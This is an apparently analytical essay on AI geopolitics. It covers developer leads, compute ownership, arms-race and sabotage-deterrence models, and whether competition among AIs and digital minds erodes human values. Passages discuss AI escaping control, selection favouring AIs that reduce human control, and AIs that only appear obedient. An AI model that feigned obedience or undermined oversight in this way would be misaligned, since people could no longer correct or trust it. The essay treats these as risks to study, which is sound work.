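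Discoveries made with internal models also suggest how close the developers are. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release. In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

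Two such coincidences within six weeks are good evidence that the companies' internal models are close in mathematical ability. They don't show how many months apart the companies are, since either could have had its result for some time before announcing it. Even a short lead could matter. If only one company had found the cryptographic weaknesses and told nobody, it might have had a serious advantage in espionage until somebody else found them.

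### Open-weight models and China

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and its developer cannot then withdraw it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. At a rate of 14 points a year, though, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. A lag in months usually measures how long ago closed models reached the same level, and catching up with today's best can take longer if closed models have sped up since. For example, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

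Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap overlaps with the one between the two countries. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Government tests by CAISI gave similar results, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about equal to OpenAI's best model from six months earlier. In hacking, it was about equal to an Anthropic model from four months earlier.

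It's unclear whether the gap is closing. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, UK AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. In October, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found Moonshot's newest model, from July, significantly weaker than the latest frontier models.

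By other measures, the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one. But percentage gaps shrink when models get nearly everything right. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a mathematics competition and Mythos Preview 99.5%, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language they scored 42% and 80%. Developers can also tune their models to public tests, or pick the tests that suit them. Moonshot's own list had Kimi K3 beating Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap conceals which capabilities the followers have and which they lack.

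Developers half a year behind the leader still have considerable power. Epoch used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Every government and large company can now run such a model without a supplier's permission, which makes it harder for any leader to be the only one with dangerous capabilities.

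### Who controls the computing power

Computing power limits how many experiments a developer can run, and increasingly how many AI researchers it can put to work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
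| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimate of OpenAI's computing power is only about 1.5 times Anthropic's. These totals include the chips that serve customers, which made up roughly half of OpenAI's computing power use in 2025.

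Ownership of computing power is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone has about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Anthropic depends on Google, a direct competitor, for much of its computing power, although its other suppliers would give it some protection if Google cut it off.

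The leading developers still use only part of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI expects they may take a much larger share within a few years. After that, they could not keep growing faster than total chip production, and one developer could expand rapidly only by outbidding the others or by getting more chips built.

The gap between countries is wider than the gap between the American companies. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the United States' share of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75% in May 2025, and China's at 15%. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Yet Z.ai produced a model only about six months behind, which suggests that followers save a great deal by learning from leaders. They may not be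 able to do this indefinitely. Segal warns that Europe, India, Japan and other middle powers will never catch up if AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly and this takes colossal amounts of computing power.

All five developers in the table belong to American companies, so they would count as one power if the US government could direct them all. How much control it has is uncertain. In a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even while Anthropic's model was supporting American military operations in Iran. Segal considers it unresolved whether companies or the state should govern AI. In China, the policy of "military-civil fusion" speeds the flow of technology from companies to the armed forces. If both governments take charge of their companies, the gap of several months between the two countries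 will matter more than the smaller gaps between American developers.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

All these measurements date from when people still did or directed most AI research. Once AI does that work, the same lead in months can produce a much larger lead in capability.

AI already does a substantial part of the research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), their success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers delegating more suitable tasks. Performance also varies widely by task. Udinmwen's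 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It counts Claude as leading when Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The two companies measure different things, so these percentages cannot show which is further along.

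The speed of progress matters more to the size of leads than the share of tasks does. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the company's historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If one developer kept progressing at 1.9 times the old rate and another at 1.5 times, the first would gain almost five months of old-rate progress on the second every year, which is more than most of the gaps between the top companies in the spring. However, METR did not run a controlled experiment, and progress may be slower on research with vaguer goals.

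Large gains in researchers' productivity produce much smaller gains in overall progress, because research also needs computing power. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that AI would have to speed up researchers' labour about fivefold to double overall progress. Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take a productivity increase about ten times larger than the one it had observed. METR's later figure fits Redwood's guess better, though it covers only some kinds of work.

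*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering most at Anthropic, less at OpenAI and substantially less at Google DeepMind. This is one observer's judgement, but if it is right, and the difference persists as AI takes over more of the research, the three will not stay as close as they are now. A deliberate slowdown could keep them close. OpenAI's chief scientist called for one in September, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

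### Forecasts of one winner or many

Forecasts of how many powers will remain are scarce, and most are individual judgements, such as Kokotajlo's. On one prediction market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, the probability was 64% that a single superintelligence would exist long enough to "become more powerful than any single government" before a second one arrived.

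That number deserves very little weight. Only about 18 people traded, they used play money, and the market's creator decides how it resolves. Some of the discussion dates from early 2023, less than twenty weeks after ChatGPT's release, so many of the traders may never have considered the close competition of 2026. The wording also fits the question poorly. An AI could be more powerful than any single government but weaker than an alliance of them. And if two superintelligences arrived together, the market would resolve to "no" even if one company or state controlled both.

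## The argument for a singleton: conflict and waste among rival powers

The main argument for a singleton is that independent powers cannot solve certain problems, even if each behaves sensibly, because nobody can make them all follow a common rule. In his 2005 note, Bostrom listed four such problems: arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolution in undesirable directions.

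Two rivals in an arms race could agree to disarm, but each would have to trust the other not to cheat. A singleton could ban the weapons and enforce the ban. Undesirable evolution is a similar problem over a longer period. Competition favours whatever spreads fastest, and only an authority over everyone could reliably prevent that.

Inequality is an odd item on the list because the danger Bostrom describes might well produce a singleton. One state, group or person gains a decisive advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. Bostrom answers that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This supports reaching an agreement before anyone has won, and it counts against a singleton that arises from winning a race.

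### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom generalised the worry about weapons. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one, Bostrom thinks hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

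Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

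| Source of danger | Bostrom's example | What could prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Very effective policing in every state |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
| Many people each do slight harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Regulation, and global governance to make every state take part |
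| A technology is unexpectedly disastrous | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, since even a coordinated world might go ahead |

The danger most relevant to rival powers is a first strike. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, fear of being struck first could have started a war that neither side wanted. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might create the same danger by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures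 to work even against superintelligence. They add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Bostrom's argument for global governance has three premises:

1. Technological development will continue, because stopping it everywhere is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in itself.
2. It will eventually produce something that devastates a semi-anarchic world.
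3. Only much stronger policing and global governance would protect against most technologies of this kind.

In support of the last premise, he argues that secrecy fails once others rediscover the idea, that punishment doesn't deter everyone, and that changing people's motives would often have to work on nearly the whole population. He also thinks it's risky to wait until the danger is obvious. The superpowers could have saved more than $10 trillion by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

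Bostrom does not say whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite make the case for a singleton, because they require only an institution that can reliably settle disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unsettled. This institution need not make states cooperate on anything else, and it might have no control over taxation or territory, which a singleton has by Bostrom's definition. It would need that control only if it couldn't enforce its few rules otherwise. Bostrom also mentions the danger of oppression under worldwide surveillance but does not weigh it against the benefits.

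### Bargaining between rational powers

One reply is that rational powers don't need a ruler to keep them from fighting. War destroys what both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two powers dispute resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting it. Fighting is then worth 30 to each side on average, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 30.

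Bargaining can still fail if the two sides disagree about their chances. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. It can also fail when power is shifting. If one side expects its chance of winning to fall to 10% next year, it may prefer to fight now, unless its rival can make a promise that will still hold once the rival is stronger.

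AI could make both problems worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that its capabilities can't be measured precisely, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Rapid AI progress could also shift power within months. But they also note that advanced AI could help states monitor arms control agreements and perhaps make binding commitments. If AI lets states make reliable commitments before it upsets the balance of power, bargaining could achieve much of what a singleton is supposed to.

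### How a small yearly risk adds up

A multipolar world risks ruinous war every year, while creating a singleton might be a one-time risk. Suppose an attempt to create a singleton has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and a multipolar world has a 1% chance of ruinous war each year. The chance of avoiding war for *t* years is then 0.99^t, which falls below one half after about 69 years. The chance of war is 63% within a century and more than 99% within five centuries. By this reasoning, even a very dangerous attempt to create a singleton could be safer in the long run than a fairly stable balance of power. Rendall and colleagues similarly call it a "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail.

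All of this depends on the assumption that the yearly risk never falls. If it does fall, the total risk may stay well below 100% however long the world lasts:

| Yearly risk starts at 1% and then | Chance that a ruinous war ever happens |
|---|---|
| stays the same | 100% |
| shrinks by 1% of its value each year | 63% |
| shrinks by 2% of its value each year | 39% |
| shrinks by 5% of its value each year | 18% |

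The total risk stays below 50% if the yearly risk shrinks by about 1.5% of its value each year. That is a slow decline, but the powers would have to sustain it for centuries, and a new weapon could reverse it.

The comparison also treats a singleton as safe once it exists. Any yearly risk of tyranny or collapse under a singleton would add up in the same way. It may be better to gamble later than now. A 1% yearly risk of war adds up to about 18% over twenty years. If people used that time to reduce the danger of the gamble from 50% to 20%, the total risk of disaster would be about 35%, compared with 50% for gambling at once.

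### The race to build the first powerful AI

Rivalry could also cause a disaster before any superintelligent powers exist. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

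A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake almost any rival by skimping on safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when:

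*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the right-hand side is above 1, every team chooses full safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

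| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when taking risks is worthwhile. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. So the danger is greatest when the top two teams are nearly level, as the leading AI companies were in 2026. Reducing enmity always helps. Among five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

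Extra teams don't always increase the danger. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

Five teams in this model produce one winner, because the first AI settles everything. The model is therefore a reason to want few developers, or friendly ones, before superintelligence arrives, but it doesn't show how dangerous a multipolar world would be afterwards. It even suggests that expecting a multipolar world could make the race safer. A team that expects to keep its independence if it loses has less reason to take risks to win, which amounts to a lower *e*.

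### Races between states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts this model to two states. Each can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make development as safe as possible. The paper allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed everything a state could gain by winning, whereas in the original model a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

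This change gives even bitter enemies a strong reason to hold back, without any authority above them. Two rival states still race if they are nearly level and fear each other more than catastrophe, but they pause if catastrophe seems bad enough. Between these extremes, each state may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races to overtake.

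In a simplified calculation, whether pausing is better than racing depends heavily on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Suppose two equal states each have an even chance of a safe win if both pause. A state that races alone is certain to come first but has a 15% chance of catastrophe. Let a safe win be worth 1 and a catastrophe −*C*. If the loser gets nothing, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so pausing is better only if *C* is above 2.3. If the loser keeps half the value of a win, pausing is worth 0.75 and is better if *C* is above 0.67. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

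Rendall and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited now but improving as fear of uncontrolled AI grows. In one poll they cite, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But governments may not follow public opinion, and President Trump still describes AI as a contest that the United States must win. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but warn that American talk of a race may convince it to start.

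A pause between two states would also leave out everyone else. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, and they expect better algorithms to eventually let superintelligence run on widely available hardware. If so, the least cautious developer could determine the outcome for everyone. This risk is a better argument for worldwide enforcement than the rivalry between the United States and China, because those two governments could settle their rivalry themselves.

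### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rival states can restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals respond with anything from covert interference in its training runs to attacks on its data centres. The rivals have reason to do so because the AI could either escape control and endanger everyone or stay under control and give its owner power over everyone else.

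Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI states are already in this position, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also argues that states could increase stability by improving their ability to watch and sabotage each other.

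*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* disputes that this is the default. A state would refrain from building superintelligence only if it believed that a rival took superintelligence seriously, would act to stop the project, and would either succeed or start a total war. Governments often fail to follow through on such threats. North Korea built nuclear weapons after judging correctly that nobody would escalate far enough to prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that deterrence can fail if one important decision-maker hasn't heard of it or doesn't believe in it.

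Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the rival's AI was plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, but by then there might be little time to act. History offers some evidence of both restraint and willingness to consider an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did so.

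Sabotage may also achieve too little. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* questions whether a delay of a few months would matter much, and predicts that human saboteurs will become less effective as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors. *Against racing to AGI* argues that any sabotage regime would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a project needs. But it points out that an unrestrained race would carry a risk of escalation too, so the danger of a sabotage campaign is not a decisive reason to prefer racing.

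Even if the threat works, it preserves several powers by preventing superintelligence. It could give states years to improve alignment or negotiate a treaty, but several powers that already had superintelligence would need another way to coexist.

### The race to colonise space

Bostrom's worry about space comes from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that colonists have different values and act independently, and that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems. Colonists use each system's resources to launch "seeds", ships that found new colonies. Those who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind those who launch new seeds as soon as it is advantageous. If expansion continues for long enough, only the colonists who can sustain the highest average speed remain at the frontier.

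The race to colonize is wasteful because frontier colonists use nearly all their resources to get ahead. At the very edge, so many seeds are destroyed in flight that, on average, only one from each colony survives to found another. The number of frontier colonies therefore does not grow, even though the colonists use up the resources of one system after another.

Bostrom took this to show that rival colonists would burn up resources that a singleton could save. Hanson's own conclusion was less bleak, comparing the expansion to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see vast unused resources and no aliens, and he left property rights and other coordination among colonies to later research. Hanson (2008) later wrote that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate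 during a "crucial era".

Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so they go through many generations, while ships that travelled very far would need only a few. The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so faster colonists don't have unlimited time to crowd out slower ones.

Colonists who care about more than speed could also race first and put what they have claimed to better use later. Their ships would need extra instructions, which would weigh almost nothing. If the instructions slowed a ship by one part in a trillion, the ship would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Error-correcting codes could protect the instructions from mutation. The colonists would still waste whatever they burned during the race, and they would have to defend what was left.

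Rivalry could cause wars as well as waste. In Nautilus, Phil Torres argued from evolutionary biology and international relations theory that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this picture largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Both dangers would be smaller if everyone agreed who could claim what. The agreement would have to be in force before the first ships left, since it would be very hard to catch them afterwards. It would not require a permanent world government if the ships could reliably carry out its terms.

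### Whether a multipolar world would last

Even if several powers survive the arrival of machine intelligence, they might not remain separate for long. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a "second transition", in which a multipolar world gives way to a singleton. For example, the first advanced machine minds might be digital copies of human brains, owned by many competing powers. One of those powers might then develop a much more capable artificial mind and gain a decisive advantage. It could use that advantage to conquer its rivals or to stop them from catching up.

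Another of his routes starts with groups of loyal copies. Human organisations become harder to run as they grow, partly because their members have their own goals and need supervision. A group of copies that all want the same thing would have much less of this problem, so it could grow far larger than a human company or state. The largest group might then absorb or defeat the rest. However, the copies would have to stay loyal as their experiences diverged, and several groups growing at similar rates might continue to balance one another.

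The powers could also unite by treaty. Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow if coordination problems become more obvious, perhaps after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make it easier to check that everyone was keeping an agreement. He notes that wider use of cryptography could instead make central control harder.

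*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that power cannot keep shifting rapidly for long, because several groups could not plausibly hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to secure their position. Its guesses are a 17% chance of a unipolar outcome, 25% of a multipolar one and 58% of existential catastrophe. But in three of its four multipolar stories, the nuclear powers end up sharing one superintelligence or obeying a treaty that superintelligent systems enforce. Those arrangements would be singletons by Bostrom's definition if they controlled enough and nobody could break them.

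A multipolar world could still last if defence becomes so strong that no breakthrough lets one power overrule the others. Even if it gives way to a singleton, the years before then could be valuable. While several powers can resist one another, each has leverage to negotiate how a singleton would work and share its benefits. Once one of them has a decisive advantage, the others can no longer insist on any terms.

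## What competition among many AIs would do to people and their values

Even if rival powers kept the peace for centuries and no AI intended harm, competition could still produce a world that few people would want. It might push wages below the cost of living, favour minds that pursue nothing but growth, and gradually take away people's influence over their economies and governments.

### Wages, capital and population

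According to *Superintelligence 17*, the chapter on multipolar scenarios in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, that governments regulate them lightly, and that property rights hold. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitute, which may be less than a person needs to live on. If a machine can do an hour of accounting for ten cents, an employer who cares only about cost will pay an accountant no more than ten cents an hour.

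Machines have mostly raised wages so far because they made workers more productive without replacing them entirely. The economist Tyler Cowen expects this to continue. He thinks people who work well with smart machines will become very rich and employ many others as something like personal servants. He also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But this principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. While machines are scarce, their time is expensive, so it makes sense to leave some work to people. That reason disappears as manufacturers build more machines at low cost.

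In a passage reproduced in *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?*, Bostrom suggests that some customers might still pay more for human-made goods, human athletes and human artists, as they do for handcrafted goods today. These jobs would depend on customers who had money from some other source.

Wages might also rise before they fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) shows a simplified path on which wages grow while people do the tasks that machines can't yet do, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages during a slow takeoff would therefore be poor evidence that workers are safe.

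The income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, and the AIs are part of that capital. Labour now receives about 60% of US output. If output grew tenfold and the owners' share rose from 40% to 100%, their total income would rise 25-fold. A household that previously got 4% of its income from savings would be as well off as before, if it kept its share of the country's capital. A household without savings would have no income except from charity or redistribution. This is why *Superintelligence 17* mentions a proposal to give every citizen a portfolio of shares at the age of 18, while wages can still pay for it.

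Even great wealth per person might not last, because digital minds can multiply much faster than people. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that average income rises only when output grows faster than population. People have far fewer children than they could afford, and children take years to grow up. An upload, a human mind copied onto a computer, could duplicate itself almost instantly, and the copy would not need to grow up. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double within days.

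If population doubles every year and output every two years, then after *t* years the population has grown by a factor of 2^t and output by a factor of 2^(t/2). Income per head has therefore shrunk by a factor of 2^(t/2), which reaches 100 after about 13 years. Faster growth in output doesn't help much if copying speeds up too:

| Output doubles every | Population doubles every | Time for income to fall from 100 times subsistence to subsistence |
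|---|---|---|
| two years | year | 13 years |
| two years | month | 7 months |
| month | week | 2 months |

Settling space would only postpone the problem. As one participant in the reading group noted, the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of an expansion, that volume grows eightfold, while a population that doubles every century grows a thousandfold.

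How soon income falls depends on who provides for new minds. If every new mind can draw on a common fund, the minds that copy themselves most will become the most common, and the population will grow until the fund can support no more. Requiring parents to endow each copy with their own money would prevent this, but such a rule is hard to reconcile with democracy. Another participant observed that many people believe everyone should be able to vote, almost everyone should be able to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. It will be hard to uphold all three principles if a rich digital mind can pay for a million copies of itself before an election.

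### Whether the copies would have good lives

Most inhabitants of such a world would be digital, so whether the world is good may depend more on their lives than on ours. *Superintelligence 18*, which summarises the next part of Bostrom's chapter, describes workers who might be much like slaves, perhaps selected to like it. Employers would often find it convenient to copy a worker for one task and switch the copy off afterwards. These workers wouldn't necessarily be unhappy. They could be free of injury and illness, and happiness might or might not make them work harder.

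Hanson took a more favourable view in *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts an economy run by emulated human brains, or "ems". Most ems descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They work most of the time and earn close to subsistence wages. But subsistence for an em means paying for computer hardware and energy, so a poor em needn't be hungry or ill, and it can spend its leisure in a comfortable virtual world. Biological humans can no longer compete for jobs, but as a group they start out owning much of the economy. Since Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so, even modest investments could make them rich.

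This disagreement is partly about whether to judge by total or average well-being, and partly about what these minds would be like. Hanson's emulated workers love, joke and form friendships because they are copies of people who did. The leading AI systems of 2026 aren't brain emulations, so there is less reason to assume that they would have these traits, or any experiences at all. Even emulated minds might not stay recognisably human for long if their owners could edit them freely.

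### Selection against what people value

Selection pressure could eventually remove the things that make life worth having. Bostrom describes two ways this might happen. In the first, uploads that buy arithmetic, language and decision-making from separate specialised modules outcompete minds that do everything themselves. Eventually there may be only modules, trading with one another in a rich, technologically advanced society where nobody is conscious. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, games and art don't raise output, so minds that never stop working outcompete the rest.

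Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He argues that we can't count on evolution to keep producing better forms of life just because it has done so until now. We would see a record of success even if life had failed on almost every planet where it began, since nobody is around on those planets to look back.

People have always danced and told jokes, so these habits may well have some evolutionary use. They may advertise qualities that are hard to observe directly, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve them under competition, because much animal display serves sexual selection and uploads would reproduce by copying. Auditors might also certify a mind's qualities using far fewer resources than a display would. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* asked why, if so, men don't already court women with audited accounts. One reply was that the first man to try it would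 look odd, which is itself a bad signal. Old forms of display may therefore last longer than Bostrom fears, but minds designed from scratch wouldn't inherit our sense of what is odd.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same reasoning to AI systems. He argues that natural selection works on anything that varies and competes, and that it usually gives selfish types an advantage over types that are altruistic towards other species. "Selfish" here describes an AI's effects, whether or not the AI intends them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish when it helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

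At first, though, people choose which AIs to copy, and they could select for obedience and good temper, as breeders did with dogs. This is an important difference from natural selection. It could last as long as buyers can tell what they are getting, but an AI that only seems obedient sells as well as one that is.

Competition can marginalise a way of life without destroying it. Suppose a group that spends nothing on art or leisure starts with 1% of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows 1% a year faster than everyone else's. It owns half the world's wealth after about 460 years and 99% after about 920. If its advantage is 10% a year, it owns half in under 50 years. Nobody else has to become poorer. Bostrom still calls this a disaster, because the growing group uses up resources that others would have put to better use. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) treats it more as a choice. People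 may decide that they don't much want to win the evolutionary game, but they must then accept that less and less of the future will resemble them.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this process. One country could tax joyless efficiency and subsidise better ways of living, but it would grow more slowly than countries that didn't. Selection would then operate between countries instead of within them. A country that foresaw this might give up its policy before it fell behind.

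### Whether competition must crowd out other values

This argument depends on how much valuing things other than growth slows a group's growth. A group that wants to build a happy civilisation can invest as single-mindedly as its rivals now and enjoy the proceeds later, like the colonists who race first and put their claims to better use afterwards. If its long-term plans slow its growth by only one part in a million a year, the ruthless group in the example above needs more than four million years to go from 1% of the world's wealth to half.

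Supporting people could also become very cheap. If food, housing and medicine for everyone take a tenth of output today, they would take a ten-thousandth after output had grown a thousandfold, as long as their prices didn't rise. An AI-run economy could easily afford that. Keeping people in charge would be a much larger disadvantage, and from the first year. A company whose managers need a day to approve each deal can't keep up with one whose AI closes deals in seconds. The reply is therefore a better argument that people would survive than that they would stay in control.

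In 2013 Paul Christiano argued that selection favours patience, and that patient people may tend to have good values. If two investors start with equal fortunes and earn 5% a year, and one reinvests all the earnings while the other spends two-fifths of them, the first will be about 47 times as rich after two centuries. People who care about the distant future should therefore end up with most of the influence over it. Christiano thought that what people want for the distant future is mostly fairly decent, whereas selfish wishes mostly concern the near term.

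*Should we expect the future to be good* disputes each step. Patient people might not gain disproportionate influence, their values might not resemble Christiano's, and even if they had both the influence and the values, they might fail to make the future good. The second doubt seems logically the most serious to me, because a fanatic who wants to impose one creed on the galaxy can be as patient as a philanthropist.

 

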